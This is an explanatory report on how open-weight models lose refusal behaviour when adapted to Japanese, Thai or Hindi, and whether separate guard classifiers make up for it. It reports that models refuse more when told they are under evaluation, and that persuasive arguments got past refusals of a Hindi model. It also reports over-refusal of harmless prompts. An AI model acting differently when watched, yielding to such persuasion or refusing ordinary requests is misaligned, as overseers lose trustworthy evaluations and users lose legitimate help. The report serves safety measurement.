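# Guard classifiers as a substitute for refusal lost when open-weight models are adapted to a new language

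## Adapted language models, refusal and guard classifiers

Meta, Google and Alibaba publish the weights of their large language model families, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what a model writes. Anyone with suitable hardware can download such an open-weight model, run it privately and, within the terms of its licence, train it further. Research groups and companies do this to make a model that handles Japanese, Thai or Hindi better than the original. The adapted model may also, unintentionally, answer harmful requests that the original developer's chat model declines. Some developers publish the adapted model with a guard classifier (a guard, for short), a separate model that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. The guard might make up for the lost refusals.

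### Adapting a model to a new language

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of mostly English text. This produces a base checkpoint, which continues whatever text it receives and may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. In instruction tuning, the developer then trains the model on requests paired with good responses, usually including some harmful requests paired with polite refusals. This produces an instruct checkpoint, the chat model that most people use.

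Adaptation repeats pretraining and instruction tuning on a smaller scale. Continued pretraining trains the model on large amounts of raw text in the new language, commonly mixed with English to preserve its earlier abilities. A new round of instruction tuning then turns it into a chat model. *Nanda Family* (Singh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) reports using 65 billion tokens of text for Hindi. Adaptation can considerably improve performance in the new language. The Swallow Project, a Japanese academic team, reports on the release page for *Gemma-2-Llama Swallow* (2025) that continued pretraining raised the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2's average score on Japanese benchmarks from 0.500 to 0.558, while its English average fell only from 0.597 to 0.595.

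The original models work in these languages, but less well and less efficiently. Llama 3's tokenizer splits the average Hindi word into 2.61 tokens and the average English word into 1.35, so the unmodified model takes about twice as many steps to write a Hindi word. Singh and colleagues reduced the Hindi average to 1.19 by adding Hindi tokens to the vocabulary.

Training a model from scratch would avoid the dependence on a foreign developer, but few groups can afford it. OLMo 3, a fully open model, took several months to train on 1,024 H100 processors and cost 2.75 million dollars (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026, *Typhoon-S*). Pipatanakul, Manakul and colleagues (2024, *Typhoon 2*) did their continued pretraining for Thai on a single machine with eight H100s. Thai text is also scarce. The same team extracted about 200 billion tokens of Thai from 40 instalments of Common Crawl, a public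 archive of the web. Removing duplicates and junk left only 44 billion, and a stricter selection left the 5 billion on which the team trained its earlier Thai models. That is far too little to teach a model about the world, which is why Pipatanakul, Jirabovonvisut and colleagues (2023, *Typhoon*) carried over the knowledge of a strong existing model.

Developers and governments also want control. The Nation's *ThaiLLM launched to strengthen Thailand's national AI capacity* lists among the advantages of the country's national model that ministries and firms can process their data inside Thailand. Open-weight models allow this regardless of who trained them. Some countries both adapt foreign models and develop their own. In Japan, where several groups adapt foreign models, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) organises a consortium of more than 2,600 participants that is developing its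 own.

### Four families of models

Swallow is a family of Japanese models from Institute of Science Tokyo and the national research institute AIST. Its earlier releases started from Llama and Gemma. Typhoon, a Thai and English family from the Thai technology company SCB 10X, has used Llama, Qwen and, for *Typhoon 2.1*, Gemma 3. SEA-LION, from the state-funded programme AI Singapore, covers Southeast Asian languages, including Thai and Tamil. It builds on Gemma, Llama and Qwen to inherit their strengths, according to IMDA's *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. Nanda is a Hindi family from a university in the United Arab Emirates and two companies. Singh and colleagues built it by continuing to pretrain Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

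These families often change their base models, so a safety result for one version may not hold for the next. On 20 February 2026, the Swallow Project (2026) released its newest models, one series built on OpenAI's gpt-oss and another on Alibaba's Qwen3. Typhoon 2 came with a guard in December 2024 and has been followed by Typhoon 2.5, built on Qwen3, and Typhoon-S, released in January 2026. SEA-LION was built on Gemma 3 in late 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, and on Qwen3.6 in a version whose model card is dated May 2026. Developers choose base models for practical reasons. Google DeepMind reports that the Typhoon team chose Gemma 3 for version 2.1 because it was compact and performed well, after finding the Llama 4 models impractically large and Qwen3 inclined to "overthink".

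The starting checkpoint varies too, even within one release. According to its page for *Qwen3 Swallow* (2026), the Swallow Project built the 8B and 30B models from base checkpoints but the 32B model from Alibaba's chat model, because Alibaba had not published the base checkpoint at that size. The newest SEA-LION, AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, had no continued pretraining. The team only distilled a larger Qwen model's outputs into it and merged weights, according to the model card, so it is related to the adapted models but not strictly one of them.

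Here, "parent model" means the original developer's instruct checkpoint, the chat model that a user would otherwise have run. The parent of Typhoon2-8B is therefore Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, even though Typhoon2-8B was trained from the Llama 3.1 base checkpoint. When training starts from a base checkpoint, the adapted model never had the refusal behavior described as "lost".

### Refusal inside the weights and a guard outside them

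A model refuses because training has made a reply such as "I can't help with that" the likely continuation of certain requests. The model generates this reply in the same way as any other text, without checking a list of forbidden topics. Refusal is therefore part of the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it without installing or enabling anything. Further training can alter refusal, as it can alter anything else in the weights.

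Developers differ widely in what they claim about the safety of their adapted models. SCB 10X warns that its base model *Typhoon2-Qwen2.5-7B* "does not have any moderation mechanisms". It claims "some level of guardrails" for its chat model *Typhoon2.5-Qwen3-4B* and asks developers to assess the risks of their own use. AI Singapore writes that its newest SEA-LION "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves safety training to others. A model that starts from Qwen's chat version may still keep some of that version's refusals, so AI Singapore's statement doesn't establish how the model behaves. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, wrote harmful requests and safe replies specific to Hindi-speaking regions and trained the Nanda models on them.

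Typhoon2-Safety, which Pipatanakul and colleagues released with Typhoon 2, is a small text classifier that can label both prompts and answers as harmful or unharmful. It is a separate download that the chat model does not call on its own, so it protects users only if they or their service provider run it and write the code that acts on its labels. Pipatanakul and colleagues justify it by pointing to the Thai language and to topics that are sensitive in Thailand but not elsewhere. Using the guard to replace refusals that the chat model lacks is a further purpose that needs separate evidence.

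### The path of one harmful prompt

Suppose a Thai chat service runs an adapted model between two filters, and someone asks it for a phone script to trick pensioners into giving up their banking passwords.

1. The service's code passes the request to the input filter, a guard that checks prompts. If the guard flags it, the code returns a fixed message and the adapted model never runs.
2. If the guard does not flag the request, it goes to the adapted model, which either refuses or writes the script.
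3. The code passes the reply, often together with the request, to the output filter, a guard that checks answers. If this guard flags the reply, the code discards it and returns the fixed message. Otherwise the user gets the script.

The script reaches the user only if the input filter, the model's own refusal and the output filter all fail on the same request. A single guard, such as Typhoon2-Safety, can filter both input and output, but a weakness in Thai would then affect both checks. The filters may also return the fixed message for a harmless request, such as one from a bank employee who asks how such calls usually go in order to warn customers. If someone downloads the adapted model and runs it at home without a guard, only the model's own refusal remains.

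### Measuring a guard and a system

Most published performance figures for guard classifiers come from tests on labelled examples. A hypothetical test might compare four guards on 100 Thai prompts, 40 harmful and 60 harmless.

| Guard | Harmful flagged (of 40) | Harmless flagged (of 60) | Recall | Miss rate | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 32 | 6 | 80% | 20% | 10% | 84% | 0.82 |
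| Nearly silent | 8 | 0 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Coin toss | 20 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Flags everything | 40 | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0.57 |

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, and the miss rate is the share that it lets through. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. Precision looks at the flags themselves and gives the share of them that fell on harmful prompts. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

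F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. The guard that rarely flags anything has 100% precision but only 20% recall, so its F1 is 2 × 1.0 × 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or 0.33. The coin flip reaches 0.44 because it catches half of the harmful prompts by chance.

In the Thai tests that Pipatanakul and colleagues ran for Typhoon 2, the guard WildGuard-7B averaged an F1 of 33.4 out of 100, below the 42.0 of random guessing. In English it had averaged 76.5. It scored below random guessing on five of the six benchmarks. The researchers published no recall figures, but if the guard's flags on those five benchmarks were at least as precise as coin flips, it must have caught fewer than half of the harmful items.

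F1 can also overstate how useful a guard is. A guard that flags everything scores above the random baseline in the table, but it would make a chat service useless. On SafeRLHF, one of the Thai benchmarks, the random score of 50.4 implies that about half of the items were harmful. A guard that flagged every item in such a set would score 66.7, which is exactly what Meta's small guard, Llama Guard 3 1B, scored. This suggests that it flagged nearly everything there, though F1 alone is not proof.

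Precision, and therefore F1, also depends on the mix of prompts. Harmful requests may be rare in ordinary traffic, say 100 in 10,000. The competent guard would then flag 80 of those 100 and, at the same false positive rate of 10%, also 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision would drop from 84% to about 7% with no change in the guard. Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix in this way, so anyone deciding whether to deploy a guard should ask for both before F1.

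The usual measure of the whole system is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that end in a harmful answer. It cannot be calculated from a guard's recall alone. Suppose the adapted model, without filters, gives harmful answers to 20 of the 40 harmful prompts, and the competent guard, as an input filter, misses 8 of the 40. The attack success rate could be anywhere from zero, if the model refuses all 8, to 20%, if it gives harmful answers to all of them. Finding the actual rate requires testing the model and the guard together.

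### What a guard would have to replace

The question is whether the adapted model with its guard has an attack success rate no higher than that of the parent model alone on the same harmful prompts in the target language, and how many harmless prompts the guard blocks to achieve that rate.

The lost refusals are those that the parent model gives in the new language and the adapted model does not. A guard may be good at catching other content without replacing these refusals. Typhoon2-Safety was trained on examples about the Thai monarchy, gambling and cannabis, among other subjects, and a high score on these may reveal little about whether it catches a fraud script that the parent would have refused to write. There may also be no loss to make up for. Singh and colleagues built a Hindi test set on which the larger Nanda model gave harmless replies in 94.8% of cases, compared with 82.8% for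 Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The smaller Nanda model and its Llama counterpart were nearly equal, at 88.0% and 88.2%. Both Nanda models had their own safety training, so these results do not carry over to adapted models without it.

Whether a guard classifier makes up for lost refusals may also differ between users of the same model. Someone who uses a hosted service gets whatever filters the operator runs. Someone who downloads the weights and leaves out the guard has only the refusals that the adapted model retains, so the comparison for that person is between the parent model and the adapted model, both without a guard.

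The natural way to test whether a guard makes up for lost refusal is to compare the adapted model and its guard with the parent model alone. This test is lenient, because an operator could put the same guard around the parent. Comparing the two models with the guard on both shows how much protection the adaptation removes in a service that would have used a filter anyway. No published test appears to make either comparison for an adapted model and the guard released with it. The F1 scores for Typhoon2-Safety come from labelled benchmark items and measure the classifier on its own.

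## Why an adapted model stops refusing

An adapted model may answer harmful requests for four different reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

- The developer started from a base checkpoint, which had little or no refusal training. There was nothing to preserve, so the developer has to teach refusal during the new instruction tuning.
- The developer started from a chat model that did refuse, and further training overwrote the refusals. The remedy is to protect them during training, for example by mixing in some safety examples.
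- The new instruction data held few or no refusals, and the developer needs to add some.
- The parent never refused reliably in the target language. Restoring the parent's behaviour would then achieve little. The developer needs new safety data in that language, or a filter that does more than the parent ever did.

These reasons often combine. A model adapted from a base checkpoint can still learn to refuse if its new instruction data include refusals, so starting from a base checkpoint does lasting harm mainly when the data also lack them.

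### The starting checkpoint

According to the release notes in Swallow LLM's *Llama 3.1 Swallow* (2024), the Swallow Project built version 0.1 of its 8B model from Meta's base checkpoint and version 0.2, released five weeks later, from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Any refusals from version 0.1 must come almost entirely from the Swallow team's own instruction tuning. Version 0.2 started with Meta's refusals and may have kept or lost them.

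The two versions share their instruction data, so comparing their answers to harmful Japanese prompts would mostly isolate the effect of the starting checkpoint. It wouldn't do so completely, because the team also improved the program code in its training text and changed the balance of Japanese and English. Version 0.3 differs from version 0.2 only in its instruction data, since both are built on the same continued-pretrained model, so comparing those two would isolate the effect of that data. The release page gives Japanese conversation scores for all three versions (0.533, 0.558 and 0.642 out of 1) but no refusal rates, which anyone could measure because the weights are public.

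The model card for the team's previous generation, Swallow LLM's *llama-3-swallow-70b-instruct-v0.1* (2024), warns that the models "have not been tuned to ensure outputs align with human intent and safety considerations". The models may still refuse some requests. The team made the chat versions with instruction tuning and a chat vector (the weight difference between a chat model and its base checkpoint), which may have carried over some of Meta's refusals. The models' actual refusal rate remains an open question.

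### The instruction data

Pipatanakul and colleagues started every Typhoon 2 text model from a base checkpoint, so the instruction data matter a great deal there. The general instruction set has about 400,000 examples:

| Source | Examples |
|---|---|
| Public English collections, named (SystemChat, Capybara, OpenChat, Flan) | 83,000 |
| Public English collections, "Others" | 160,000 |
| Instructions with checkable constraints, Thai and English | 150,000 |
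| General Thai instructions | 10,000 |
| Examples that give the model its personality | 350 |

None of this data is labeled as safety data, but the paper does not break down the "Others", which make up 40% of the set. The team also used an unspecified part of Tulu 3, a public instruction collection that the breakdown does not list separately. Either the "Others" or the Tulu 3 data could contain refusals. Further training data covered mathematics, programming, calls to external tools and long documents. The paper's safety section describes only the guard.

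The team chose its data by how well the resulting models followed instructions, held a conversation, stayed in Thai, and handled tasks such as mathematics and code. None of these tests measured whether a model declined harmful requests, so the team could have dropped a source full of refusals without seeing any change in the scores. The 70B model may still refuse some harmful requests, because the team merged it with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

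Refusals can also enter instruction data without anyone labelling them. For Llama 3.1 Swallow, the team took real users' prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations, and translated them into Japanese. For versions 0.1 and 0.2, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct wrote several replies to each Japanese prompt and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored them. For version 0.3, Gemma 2 27B did both. The team then used the scores to select replies for the training data. If the model writing the replies refused a harmful request, that refusal could have ended up in the data. If helpful answers scored higher, though, the selection might have removed refusals. Finding out how many remain would require searching the examples.

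Singh and colleagues gave the Hindi family Nanda explicit safety data. For the 10B model, *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) reports continued pretraining of Llama 3 by block expansion, followed by instruction tuning. Block expansion inserts new layers into the network and usually trains only those, leaving the original weights unchanged, but the new layers can still change what the model writes. The small Nanda model scored nearly the same as its Llama counterpart on the developers' Hindi test, as expected if the safety data worked, but the test cannot separate the effect of the data from that of block expansion.

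*Airavata* (2024) describes an older Hindi model made by instruction-tuning OpenHathi, which the Indian company Sarvam AI had built by extending Llama 2. Airavata's developers did no continued pretraining of their own. They published their instruction datasets, so anyone can check those for refusals.

### How further training overwrites refusal

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data could make it more willing to produce harmful answers. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat this as catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose an earlier skill while it learns a new one. It happens gradually:

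1. The training program gives the model a batch of new text, such as Thai news or solved mathematics problems, and computes the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the tokens that actually come next.
2. The program computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way.
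3. Many of those weights also help to produce refusals. The step may make a refusal more likely or less likely, but the batch contains no harmful requests, so the loss does not register the difference.
4. Over thousands of steps these side effects add up. A request that used to produce "I can't help with that" almost every time may now produce the first line of an answer.

For a single small step, the side effect on refusal is approximately

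change in refusal loss ≈ −(step size) × (g_task · g_refusal)

Here g_task is the gradient on the new text, and g_refusal is the gradient on a set of harmful requests paired with refusals. Their dot product is positive when they point in broadly the same direction, and a training step on the new text then strengthens refusal too. When it is negative, the step raises the refusal loss. The new text can be harmless in either case. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also attributes the damage to the weight updates that harmless data cause, and suggests that this damage is a structural property of fine-tuning.

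Alssum and colleagues tested whether methods designed against forgetting would also preserve refusal. They took the base checkpoint of Llama 2 7B and gave it safety training of their own, with 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests that merely look harmful. They then fine-tuned this model on one of three harmless tasks: 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify by sentiment, or 10,000 programming exercises. Finally, they put harmful prompts from three test sets to each resulting model and used Llama Guard 3 8B, a guard from Meta, to judge the answers. The attack success rates, averaged over the test sets, were:

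| Training method | After mathematics | After sentiment | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| DER | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

EWC (elastic weight consolidation) penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the safety training. A-GEM keeps a store of safety examples and computes their gradient alongside each update. If the dot product is negative, it removes the conflicting part of the update:

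g_task − [(g_task · g_refusal) ÷ ‖g_refusal‖²] × g_refusal

Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful prompts with the scores the safety-trained model gave each possible next token. During the new training, it penalizes the model whenever its scores on those prompts move away from the stored ones.

The A-GEM result is good evidence for the forgetting explanation. The method changes only the part of each update that conflicts with refusal, which reduced attack success after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.9%. The model still learned most of the mathematics, solving 22.6% of the test problems compared with 24.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The method used only 5% as many safety examples as task examples, or 250 for mathematics.

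Protecting refusal also made models refuse more harmless prompts that only sound dangerous. In separate runs with a tenth of the task data replaced by harmful examples, Alssum and colleagues found that models trained with DER refused 9% to 16% of these prompts, compared with about 1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

The spread across tasks, from 6.2% to 66.0%, also shows how much depends on the new data. How the model first learned to refuse matters too. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), two versions of Llama 3 8B were further trained on the same 7,473 mathematics problems. One had learned a fixed refusal, and the other had learned from refusal targets built by a method called NEST. Both then refused fewer of 520 harmful prompts, but the NEST version's refusals fell by less. A developer therefore can't estimate the loss for Meta's or Alibaba's chat models from an experiment in which researchers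 themselves added the refusals shortly beforehand.

### From short fine-tuning to billions of tokens

These experiments used thousands of English examples. Nanda's continued pretraining used 65 billion Hindi tokens. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* mentions a Hindi adaptation of a four-billion-parameter Nemotron model that used 400 billion tokens, half Hindi and half English. No published study appears to measure refusal before and after continued pretraining at this scale.

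The closest evidence comes from Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They wrote 1,000 harmless prompts and replies with the help of a Google model and translated them from English into eight languages, including Hindi. They fine-tuned six small chat models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on each language separately, then tested every model with 440 harmful prompts in English and in the language it was fine-tuned on.

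The effect of training on refusal differed by model. Gemma 3 1B complied with harmful prompts far more often after training in almost any language, frequently twice as often as before. Llama 3.2 3B complied more often when tested in English, whatever the training language, but when tested in the training language it did so only for Hindi, English, Portuguese and Spanish. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, mostly complied less. The training may have damaged it, since it also answered fewer harmless requests. Changes in general ability did not predict changes in refusal.

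Gemma 3 4B generally became stricter in English after fine-tuning in other languages, but the version trained on Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as the original model had. A developer who tested only in English would have concluded that safety had improved.

Continued pretraining might well do more damage than this, because it involves far more updates and often changes all of the model's weights, as it did for Typhoon's models of up to 8B parameters. Hawkins and colleagues and Alssum and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices (LoRA). But the training data also differs. A thousand examples in which an assistant answers every request may teach a chat model to answer everything, while raw text such as a newspaper article doesn't teach that directly.

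Results for English ability suggest that the training mixture greatly affects how much a model loses during adaptation. The first Swallow 7B model lost 6.1 points on its English average after continued pretraining, while Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B lost only 0.6. Swallow LLM credits the smaller loss to careful data selection. The Typhoon team made half of its pretraining mixture English to preserve English ability. But ordinary English text contains few harmful requests followed by refusals, so a mixture that preserves English may do little to preserve refusal.

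The short experiments therefore make some loss of refusal plausible in any model that started from a chat checkpoint, and they justify testing for it, but they can't be used to estimate its size. They hardly apply to the continued pretraining of the many adapted models that started from a base checkpoint, because those models had little refusal to overwrite.

### Parents that never refused reliably

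Some parent models comply with many harmful requests in the target language even before adaptation. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated 572 harmful English prompts into 13 languages and counted how often three chat models complied. All three are parents of adapted models in the Swallow or Typhoon families.

| Chat model | English | Japanese | Thai |
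|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 22.2% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 5.4% | 4.5% |

Llama complied with about 11 of the 572 prompts in English and 143 in Japanese. If a Japanese model adapted from Llama also complied with 143, the adaptation would have caused no overall loss of refusals, though comparing the adapted model with Llama in English would suggest a severe loss. The choice of parent model also matters, since Gemma complied with far fewer prompts in both Asian languages.

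Wang and colleagues also studied why refusal weakens outside English. They found that models represent refusal internally in much the same way in every language that the safety training effectively covers, but distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones most clearly in English. Refusal learned in one language can therefore carry over to another if the model recognises the request as harmful. English safety examples might help a Thai model for this reason, but Wang and colleagues did not test adapted models, and Thai examples would address the recognition problem more directly.

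The evidence for Indic languages is harder to interpret. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports tests of ten models in 12 languages with 6,000 prompts specific to South Asian culture. A Qwen model gave unsafe answers in 49.5% of cases and a Mistral model in 45.5%, compared with 18.7% across all ten. Both rates are high for unadapted models, but without an English figure for the same prompts, they don't show how much of the problem comes from the language.

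Low compliance in a parent model can also be misleading. Before fine-tuning, the small models that Hawkins and colleagues tested usually complied less often in other languages than in English, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite in larger models. A model with one billion parameters may be unable to write a usable answer in Greek or Irish. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that some of the increase in compliance after fine-tuning could reflect better command of the language. Adaptation could therefore make a model more dangerous without removing any refusals, so testers should record confused or irrelevant replies separately from refusals.

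### Telling the causes apart

The easiest check is to run the parent model on the same harmful prompts in English and in the target language. For Thai, the prompts could come from a set such as ThaiSafetyBench. The model card or release notes should then give the starting checkpoint, which rules overwriting in or out as a main cause. Separating the effects of continued pretraining and instruction tuning requires a copy of the model saved between the two stages. Developers have this copy, and some publish it. The Swallow team, for example, released Llama 3.1 Swallow 8B v0.2 both before and after instruction tuning.

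| Cause | How it shows | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Training began from a base checkpoint | The parent refuses and the adapted model does not, and the release notes name a base checkpoint | Give the base checkpoint and the parent the same new instruction tuning, without continued pretraining. Only the version built on the parent refuses |
| Further training overwrote refusal | The release notes name a chat model as the starting point, and the adapted model refuses less than that model in at least one language | Test the model before and after each training stage. The refusal rate falls during a stage, and falls less when the developer repeats that stage with safety examples mixed in |
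| The instruction data held few refusals | The adapted model rarely refuses, and its documentation lists no safety data | Search the examples for refusals and find few. Repeat the instruction tuning with refusals added, and the model refuses more |
| The parent never refused reliably in the language | The parent refuses in English but complies with many of the same prompts in the target language | Compare parent and adapted model prompt by prompt in the target language. The adapted model answers few requests that the parent had refused |

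## Measuring the loss of refusal in the target language

To find out whether an adapted model has lost refusals, a tester gives the same harmful prompts to the adapted model and its parent, in English and in the target language, and compares their answers to each prompt. The difference between the two models in the target language measures the loss. Comparing the parent's answers in the two languages helps show whether its refusals carried over to the target language before adaptation.

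In the closest published precedent for this procedure, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts to four chat models in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Most of their method applies here, although they were studying how models react to being told about a test and did not compare an adapted model with its parent.

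### Choosing the prompts

The harmful prompts need the same content in both languages. Translation models sometimes refuse or soften a harmful request, and a softened prompt makes any model look safer. Garg and colleagues translated their prompts with Claude Opus, scored each translation with an automatic quality model, and asked native speakers to check whether a small sample was fluent and kept the harmful intent.

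Translated prompts also miss local harms. AnswerCarefully, the main Japanese safety test set, consists of questions that annotators wrote from scratch. *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of the questions had some culture-specific content, even though nobody told the annotators to include Japanese topics. Native speakers should therefore write some of the prompts.

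A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful prompts, so the test also needs harmless prompts that look risky. *大規模言語モデルのための日本語安全性境界テスト* (黒澤, 高山 and colleagues, 2025) pairs each harmless prompt of this kind in Japanese with a similar unsafe one. For example, a model can safely answer a question about how to rob a bank in the game Grand Theft Auto V, but should refuse the same question about a real bank. Two of the eight models tested had the same overall score of 2.17 out of 3, but one did better on the harmless prompts and the other on the harmful ones.

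Developers disagree about which questions are safe to answer. 黒澤 and colleagues treat questions about fictional violence as safe, but note that AnswerCarefully lists a question about the best weapon for hunting a video-game monster among those a model should not answer. The tester has to settle such cases before seeing any answers. It also helps to include some entirely ordinary questions, as Garg and colleagues did, because some models refuse even those. In the *IndicSafe* tests, a Mistral model refused 61.6% of the harmless control prompts in Punjabi.

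### Fixing the settings

A chat model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Garg and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token, so a repeated run should give the same answer. This makes comparison easy but can hide occasional failures to refuse. A model that normally refuses a request nine times out of ten will probably refuse it under greedy decoding, even though one user in ten gets the harmful answer. 黒澤 and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and collected three answers to each prompt, which is closer to ordinary use. Either method works if both models are tested the same way.

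Newer models also let the user choose how much they reason before answering. 五十里, 福田 and colleagues (2026) found in *JMT-Safety* that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to 3.6% of Japanese prompts at high reasoning effort and 7.4% at low effort. An adapted model and its parent could therefore differ only because they were tested at different effort levels.

The wording around the prompt matters even more. When Garg and colleagues added a note saying that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation, refusal of harmful prompts rose for every model in every language, by an average of 13.8 percentage points. A note that mentioned only logging for service quality added 2.5 points. In the Indic languages, the evaluation note also raised refusal of harmless prompts from 6.9% to 11.3%. The size of the effect varied between models, so such a note could hide a real difference between the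 parent and adapted models or create a false one. A tester should use the same instructions as the real service and leave out any mention of a test.

### Labelling the answers

Testers usually have another language model, the judge, label the answers, because there are thousands of them, too many to read. Garg and colleagues gave their judge the prompt and the answer, but not the name of the model that wrote it, and had it label each answer as refusal, compliance or unusable. The "unusable" label keeps language failures separate from refusals. In *IndicSafeEval*, Mondal, Mamta and colleagues (2026) used persuasive arguments to get around refusals. This worked on the Hindi-adapted Nanda 10B in 68.3% of cases in Hindi but only 23.2% in Punjabi. They warn that low success rates like the Punjabi one may reflect weak language skills.

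A second judge shows whether the result depends on the choice of the first. Garg and colleagues had GPT-6 Luna relabel 7,200 answers, and the two judges reached a kappa of 0.88, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A native speaker of each Indic language then reviewed 320 labels. Agreement was high in four languages, but in Telugu kappa was only 0.56, and four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements. The two model judges had agreed well in every language, so comparing them would not have revealed this problem.

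For the human check, several people should label the answers without seeing the judge's verdict. Garg and colleagues had one reviewer per language, who could see the verdict. *慎重な安全性評価* (高橋, 2025) describes a Japanese evaluation in which three raters scored each answer and disagreed about whether it was safe in 566 of 2,196 cases. One model, asked which fuel burns best for setting fire to a house, replied with general remarks about gas stoves. Two raters gave this the worst score, and the third considered it safe but not useful.

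LLM judges are better at ranking models than at labelling single answers. Suzuki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.51 between GPT-4's scores for individual answers and the average of three human raters, which rose to 0.67 when GPT-4 could see a reference answer. *llm-jp-judge* (中山, 児玉 and colleagues, 2025) compared average scores for 12 models and found a correlation of at least 0.90 between judge and humans on every safety measure. Errors on single answers partly cancel in an average, but they directly affect a prompt-by-prompt comparison.

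The same version of the judge must also score both models. On the 336 AnswerCarefully test questions, 中山 and colleagues reported an average of 4.13 out of 5 for GPT-4o, with GPT-4o itself as the judge. The model card for NII's llm-jp-4, in the copy at FriendliAI, reports 4.00 for the same version of GPT-4o, with GPT-5.4 as a stricter judge. An adapted model's new score therefore can't be compared with its parent's score from an older publication.

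### How many prompts a test needs

A different set of prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different attack success rate. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the 95% interval is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

At an attack success rate of 10%, this gives the following margins.

| Test | Prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A small in-house test | 100 | ± 5.9 points |
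| AnswerCarefully, version 1 test set | 183 | ± 4.3 points |
| AnswerCarefully, version 2 test set | 336 | ± 3.2 points |
| ThaiSafetyBench | 1,954 | ± 1.3 points |

These margins apply to one model. To compare two, the tester can pair their answers, since both models answered the same prompts. Suppose the parent model gives harmful answers to 10 of 100 prompts and the adapted model to 20.

| | Adapted model refuses | Adapted model gives a harmful answer |
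|---|---|---|
| Parent refuses | 76 | 14 |
| Parent gives a harmful answer | 4 | 6 |

The adapted model lost 14 refusals and gained 4. The McNemar test, which Garg and colleagues also used, ignores the 82 prompts on which the models agree and calculates how often a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur if gains and losses were equally likely. That probability is about 3%, so the loss is probably real. A split of 18 to 8 would also be a net loss of 10 points, but its probability would be about 8%, above the usual 5% threshold.

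A test with 100 prompts can detect a collapse of refusal, such as a rise in attack success from 10% to 40%, but not a rise from 10% to 12%. Even if every change goes in the same direction, the outcome must change on at least six prompts for the result to be statistically significant at the 5% level. A model that gives no harmful answers to 100 prompts may still have a true attack success rate of up to about 3%.

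With 1,954 prompts, a rise from 10% to 12% is a net loss of 39 refusals. If the adapted model lost 117 refusals and gained 78, chance would produce a split this uneven about 0.5% of the time. A large test reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct a judge that mislabels Thai answers. Prompts built from a common template also add less information than the same number of independent prompts.

### ThaiSafetyBench

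The largest of these tests is in Thai. *ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 1,954 harmful prompts from three sources.

- Translations of an English test set, Do-Not-Answer, make up 48.1%. Grok 3 produced the first drafts, and Thai annotators corrected them, watching for prompts that Grok had refused or altered.
- Another 19.2% came from Thai safety data that the Typhoon team had used for Typhoon 2. The researchers removed irrelevant, unreadable and mislabelled items.
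- The remaining 32.7% are new. Grok 3 wrote some, and the researchers made others by fitting false stories from Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center into templates. Annotators also wrote prompts that violate the rules in an official guide to Thai manners.

About half of the prompts (51.9%) deal with specifically Thai matters, such as border disputes, etiquette and the monarchy. The public version leaves out the 65 prompts on the monarchy to comply with Thai regulations.

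Each model answered at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro independently labelled every answer as harmful or not, and the researchers averaged the two attack success rates for each model. The two judges ranked the 24 models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.974, but Gemini generally labelled fewer answers as harmful. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any single model's rate.

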